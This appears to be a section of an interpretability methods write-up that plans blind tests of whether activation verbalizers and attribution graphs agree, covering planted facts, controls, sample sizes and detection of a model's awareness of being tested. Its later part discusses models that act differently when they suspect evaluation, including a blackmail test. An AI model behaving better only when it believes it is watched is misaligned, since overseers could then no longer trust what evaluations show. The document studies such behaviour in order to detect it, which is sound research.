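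Both methods should be read at that token, and a pilot should check whether it is a good choice. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests of models with a secret word, verbalizations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. But when a model had made up a fact, verbalizations were about equally likely to reveal this anywhere in the made-up passage.

Planted countries have the same weakness as trained-in quirks, because "Mexico" also stands out from the prompt. The team should therefore add a second set of at least 82 ordinary prompts. Success on the planted set shows that the methods can agree for the right reason. The ordinary prompts test whether they still do when nobody has made the content stand out.

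### Four controls

| Control | What the team changes | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only writer | A language model writes the paragraph from the prompt and output alone | Its paragraph matches the graph as often as the verbalizer's does |
| Swapped activations | The verbalizer receives the activation from another prompt | Its text still matches the graph for the original prompt |
| Swapped graphs | The labeller receives the features from another prompt | The labels still match the original verbalization |
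| Same wording, different state | Both methods read the other copy of the model | Either reading names the same country as before |

**The text-only writer** is the most important control. If it matches the graph as well as the verbalizer does, the agreement is no evidence that the verbalizer read anything from the activations, although it may still have done so.

This control is likely to do well. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested verbalizers on simple facts, such as a country's currency. A verbalizer trained on LatentQA's questions was right 64% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B's activations, and the same Llama model was right just as often when it read the text instead. With Ministral 8B, the verbalizer scored 61% and the model reading the text scored 68%. When Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer knowledge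 that the target model lacked, the verbalizer often answered from its own knowledge.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran a similar control on explanations of behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters to a and b, it did so in only 1 of 30. They gave an AI agent many such transcripts and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Also giving the agent an NLA, an activation oracle or SAE features didn't improve its predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B.

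They also re-examined four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: the switch to Russian, the false report of 491, the couplet and answer thrashing. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. These guesses show how easily a writer with no access to activations could have produced a matching paragraph, though they don't establish the cause.

The result can depend on which model is the writer, since a strong model such as Claude Opus 4.8 infers much more from a document than Qwen3-8B does. The team should use one writer based on the same model as the verbalizer and one much stronger model, and ask both for the length and format that the NLA uses. If the verbalizer beats only the weaker writer, its output may contain only what a good reader could infer from the document.

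Giving the verbalizer the activation for another invented person, while keeping everything else the same, shows how much of the match comes from generic claims or a lenient judge. Dingeto similarly used mismatched activations to find the chance level for reconstruction.

**Swapped graphs** test whether the labels depend on the features or only on the prompt. The labeller is given the right prompt with features from another prompt's graph. This swap happens before labelling, unlike the one in the earlier correction for chance. A program such as the one by Patel and colleagues reads the prompt while grouping features, so it might produce a "Texas" supernode for any question about Dallas. If the labels still fit the original verbalization after the swap, they came from the prompt.

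The two copies of the model let a team test the same wording with different internal states. A team that can't fine-tune could instead inject a concept during the run, as Bazzani and Mossing did with 58 concepts, but it would have to add the injected vector to the graph as a separate node.

A retrieval program would be a useful extra control. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, stored 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B with the text around each one. To describe a new activation, a language-model agent looks up similar ones and works out what their texts have in common, without seeing the prompt. The method requires no training and was better than an activation oracle and an SAE at finding the main concepts in a passage. If such a program matches the graph as well as the verbalizer does, the agreement concerns the activations, but the verbalizer has added nothing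 beyond what a search for similar text provides.

### The convergence test

For the planted questions, a country counts as the graph's answer if, after pruning with the default settings, the graph has a supernode for that country at the last token of the person's name, in a layer the NLA can cover. The verbalizer's answer is the country that appears in at least three of five sampled texts. The two methods agree if they give the same country.

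The prediction is that the graph and the verbalization will agree on most prompts in both copies, and that both will change from Mexico to Argentina when the copy changes. A writer who sees only the text can't follow that change. If the graphs for the two copies show different countries, a paragraph that names one country can match at most one of them, so the writer can agree with the graphs at most 50% of the time on average.

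Agreement of 50% or less between the graph and the verbalizer would count against the claim that they converge on the activation's content. It would also count against the claim if the verbalizer named Mexico for both copies, even if it matched every graph from copy A. On the ordinary prompts, the claim fails if the verbalizer does no better than the text-only writers.

Because the team knows the answers, it can also measure how often both methods make the same error. Suppose each method names the wrong country of the pair 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both methods will be wrong in about 1% of the 164 readings (82 people in two copies), or one or two cases. Ten such cases would be strong evidence that the errors have a common cause. The model itself may have mixed up the two countries, so the team should check the probe before attributing the errors to the methods.

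The verbalizer's tendency to invent details is also easy to measure. If the training texts never mention anyone's profession, every profession in a verbalization is invented.

### The divergence test

The two methods should also part where the model encodes something but doesn't use it. The team can test this with a second prompt about the same person:

> Ilse Tarn: this person's first name is

The model can answer "Ilse" without using the country. The activation at "Tarn" is the same as in the language question, because later words can't affect earlier positions. The verbalization should therefore still mention Mexico, and there is no need to run it again. The pruned graph should contain Mexico for the language question but not for the first-name question.

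If the graph keeps the Mexico supernode equally often for both questions, it reflects what is present rather than what the model uses. The team should also check the full graph for the first-name question, where the Mexico features should still be active but have little influence on the output. If those features are missing from the full graphs for both questions, the dictionary probably has no suitable feature, and the test can't show whether the graph tracks what the model uses.

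The verbalizer can also fail. If the probe recovers the country from the activation but the verbalizer rarely mentions it, the verbalizer's omission of other content is weak evidence that the activation lacks that content.

There is already some evidence that verbalizations leave out how a model uses the information they describe. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied prompt edits that changed a model's behaviour. The NLA texts usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of these edits. The researchers suggest that finding the connection may require access to the model's circuits, which an attribution graph is meant to provide. Matched interventions on the original model can then test whether removing Mexico affects "Spanish" but not "Ilse".

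### Running it blind

Three people are enough, one for each method and one to hold the key.

1. **Run a pilot.** Use about 20 invented people who won't appear in the main test. Choose the token, the number of samples, the pruning thresholds and the instructions for the judge, then change nothing.
2. **Filter the questions.** Drop any person for whom either copy answers correctly less than 80% of the time. Do this before anyone sees a graph or a verbalization.
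3. **Write the predictions.** State the main comparison, how to count silence and which results would count against each claim. Put a dated copy somewhere the team can't edit it.
4. **Mix in the controls.** The key-holder runs both tools, gives each item a random code and adds the text-only paragraphs and swapped items. Nobody else knows which items are controls or which copy they come from.
5. **Make two separate lists.** One analyst labels the graphs without seeing any paragraphs. The other turns the paragraphs into claims without seeing any graphs.
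6. **Match the lists.** A judge compares them without seeing the prompts. The key-holder reveals the key only when all the matches are final.

Language models can do the analysts' work if each starts in a fresh session without access to the other's notes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took some similar precautions in their audit of the altered Claude 3.5 Haiku. They adjusted their automatic grader until it matched their own marks on 22 reports, then froze it and applied it to every run. They also chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the paper that introduced the altered model.

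### How many prompts

On ordinary prompts, a text-only writer can guess a good deal. Suppose its paragraphs match the graph on 60% of prompts and the verbalizer's match on 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs this many prompts in each condition:

```
n  =  ( 1.96·√(2·p̄·(1−p̄))  +  0.84·√(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)) )²  /  (p₁ − p₂)²

   =  ( 1.96·√0.42  +  0.84·√0.40 )²  /  0.04

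   ≈  81.1,  so 82
```

Here p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.6 and p̄ is their average, 0.7. The number of prompts needed rises quickly as the gap between p₁ and p₂ shrinks, and distinguishing 80% from 70% requires 294 per condition.

The formula assumes different prompts in each condition. If the verbalizer and the writer describe the same prompts, the team can use McNemar's test, as Li and colleagues did, which uses only the prompts where exactly one of the two matches the graph. If the verbalizer alone matches on 25% of prompts and the writer alone on 5%, 57 prompts are enough. The team won't know these shares in advance, so planning for 82 prompts is reasonable.

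With 82 prompts per condition, the margin of error on the difference is about ±14 percentage points, so a result of "no difference" would not rule out a modest advantage for the verbalizer.

The unit of analysis is the prompt. All the claims in one verbalization come from the same activation, so if the verbalizer describes that activation incorrectly, several of them will be wrong together. The usual adjustment divides the total number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per prompt and ρ is the correlation between claims from the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, 90 claims from nine prompts with ten claims each are equivalent to about 16 independent observations.

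The workload is manageable. If each request returns one sample, five samples for each of 82 ordinary prompts require 410 requests, which would take about three and a half hours at Neuronpedia's rate limit. Labelling the graphs will take much longer unless the team automates it.

### Two concepts and two methods

The two methods can have a high match rate because both respond to the right concept, or because both give high scores to everything on certain prompts. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to tell these cases apart. It requires measuring at least two concepts, each with at least two methods.

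Suppose the team scores every prompt for "being tested" and for "deception". The graph's score is the total influence of the features with that label, and the verbalizer's score is the share of sampled texts that mention the concept. The matrix contains the correlations between these scores across prompts. With invented numbers:

| | Graph: tested | Graph: deception | Text: tested | Text: deception |
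| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Graph: tested** | | | | |
| **Graph: deception** | 0.45 | | | |
| **Text: tested** | **0.60** | 0.20 | | |
| **Text: deception** | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.45 | |

The correlation between two methods' scores for the same concept is 0.60. It should be clearly above zero and higher than the other two correlations. It is well above 0.20, the correlation between different concepts measured by different methods. The harder comparison is with 0.45, the correlation between two concepts measured by the same method. If the same-concept correlation were only 0.40, a graph's score for "being tested" would be more closely related to its score for "deception" than to the verbalizer's score for "being tested".

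If each score is simply the sum of a concept effect, a method effect and noise, the numbers can be split up:

```
share from the concept    0.60
share from the method     0.45 − 0.20         =  0.25
noise                     1 − 0.60 − 0.25     =  0.15
```

The 0.20 comes from comparing different concepts using different methods, so it reflects how closely the two concepts are related. Subtracting it from 0.45 leaves 0.25, the part due to sharing a method.

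This calculation assumes that the two methods make errors independently. If the word "exam" in a prompt makes both of them overstate "being tested", that shared error contributes to the concept's correlation of 0.60. Adding the text-only writer as a third method helps expose this. If its scores for "being tested" also correlate at 0.60 with the graph's, the wording of the prompts could explain the whole result.

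With 82 prompts, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.72, so the team couldn't be confident that the true correlation exceeds 0.45. Estimating the matrix therefore takes more prompts than estimating the match rates.

### Testing without a known answer

Researchers can't be sure they have made a model believe it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that should make this belief more or less likely in Claude Opus 4.6, and predicted how the verbalizations would change. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the verbalization for any of them referred to a test.

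| Manipulation | Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare 16 evaluations with real use | More awareness in the evaluations | Above 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 |
| Steer towards or away from the idea of being tested | Awareness rises or falls to match | As predicted on all six evaluations |
| Rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all 11, though several differences were within the noise |

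The steering vector came from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. In one example, the rewriting turned a formal multiple-choice question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory.

In 7 of the 10 evaluations where the measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Without that second source of evidence, the researchers needed to know how often the measure flagged transcripts by mistake. In real coding sessions, it flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor.

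A floor based on 50 transcripts is uncertain. Two in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation at 6% isn't clearly above the floor. The rule also turns a small error rate per token into a larger one per transcript. If mistakes at different tokens were independent, a grader that was wrong on one token in 1,200 would flag about 4% of transcripts.

In the blackmail test, the verbalizations indicated awareness of being tested less often than the model's own words did. It was the only evaluation where the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. Sampling is one cause of the shortfall. If 40 tokens of a 3,000-token response concern the suspicion, 50 random tokens will miss all of them about half the time. Better sampling wouldn't catch every case, because the verbalizations missed the suspicion even right beside the words that expressed it. Fraser-Taliente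 and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing conditions but doesn't estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

The study is still a good example to follow. The researchers predicted the direction of each manipulation's effect, each prediction could have failed, and they reported the evaluation where the measure fell short. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out the study's main gap, which is that the activations may track only how artificial a prompt looks.

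Adding graphs could help close this gap. The team would use four groups of prompts to separate whether a prompt looks like a test from whether it is one: formal and informal evaluations, and formal and informal questions from real users. For example, a student who pastes in an exam question is a real user whose prompt looks like a test. If the features behind the verbalizer's "this is a test" are as active for the student's prompt as for a formal evaluation, those features track the format.

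Graphs would also show whether those features affect what the model does. For example, the model might behave better on a prompt in the evaluation than in real use. If a suspicion of being tested is responsible, the graph for the first word where the two answers differ should contain a path from suspicion features to that word, and suppressing those features should produce the answer the model gives in real use. If the verbalizations mention a test but there is no such path and suppression has no effect, the best interpretation is that the model encodes something about tests but doesn't use it at that point.

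The team would have to start with short prompts. The blackmail transcripts are thousands of tokens long, and the review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others lists building attribution graphs for contexts of that length as an open problem.
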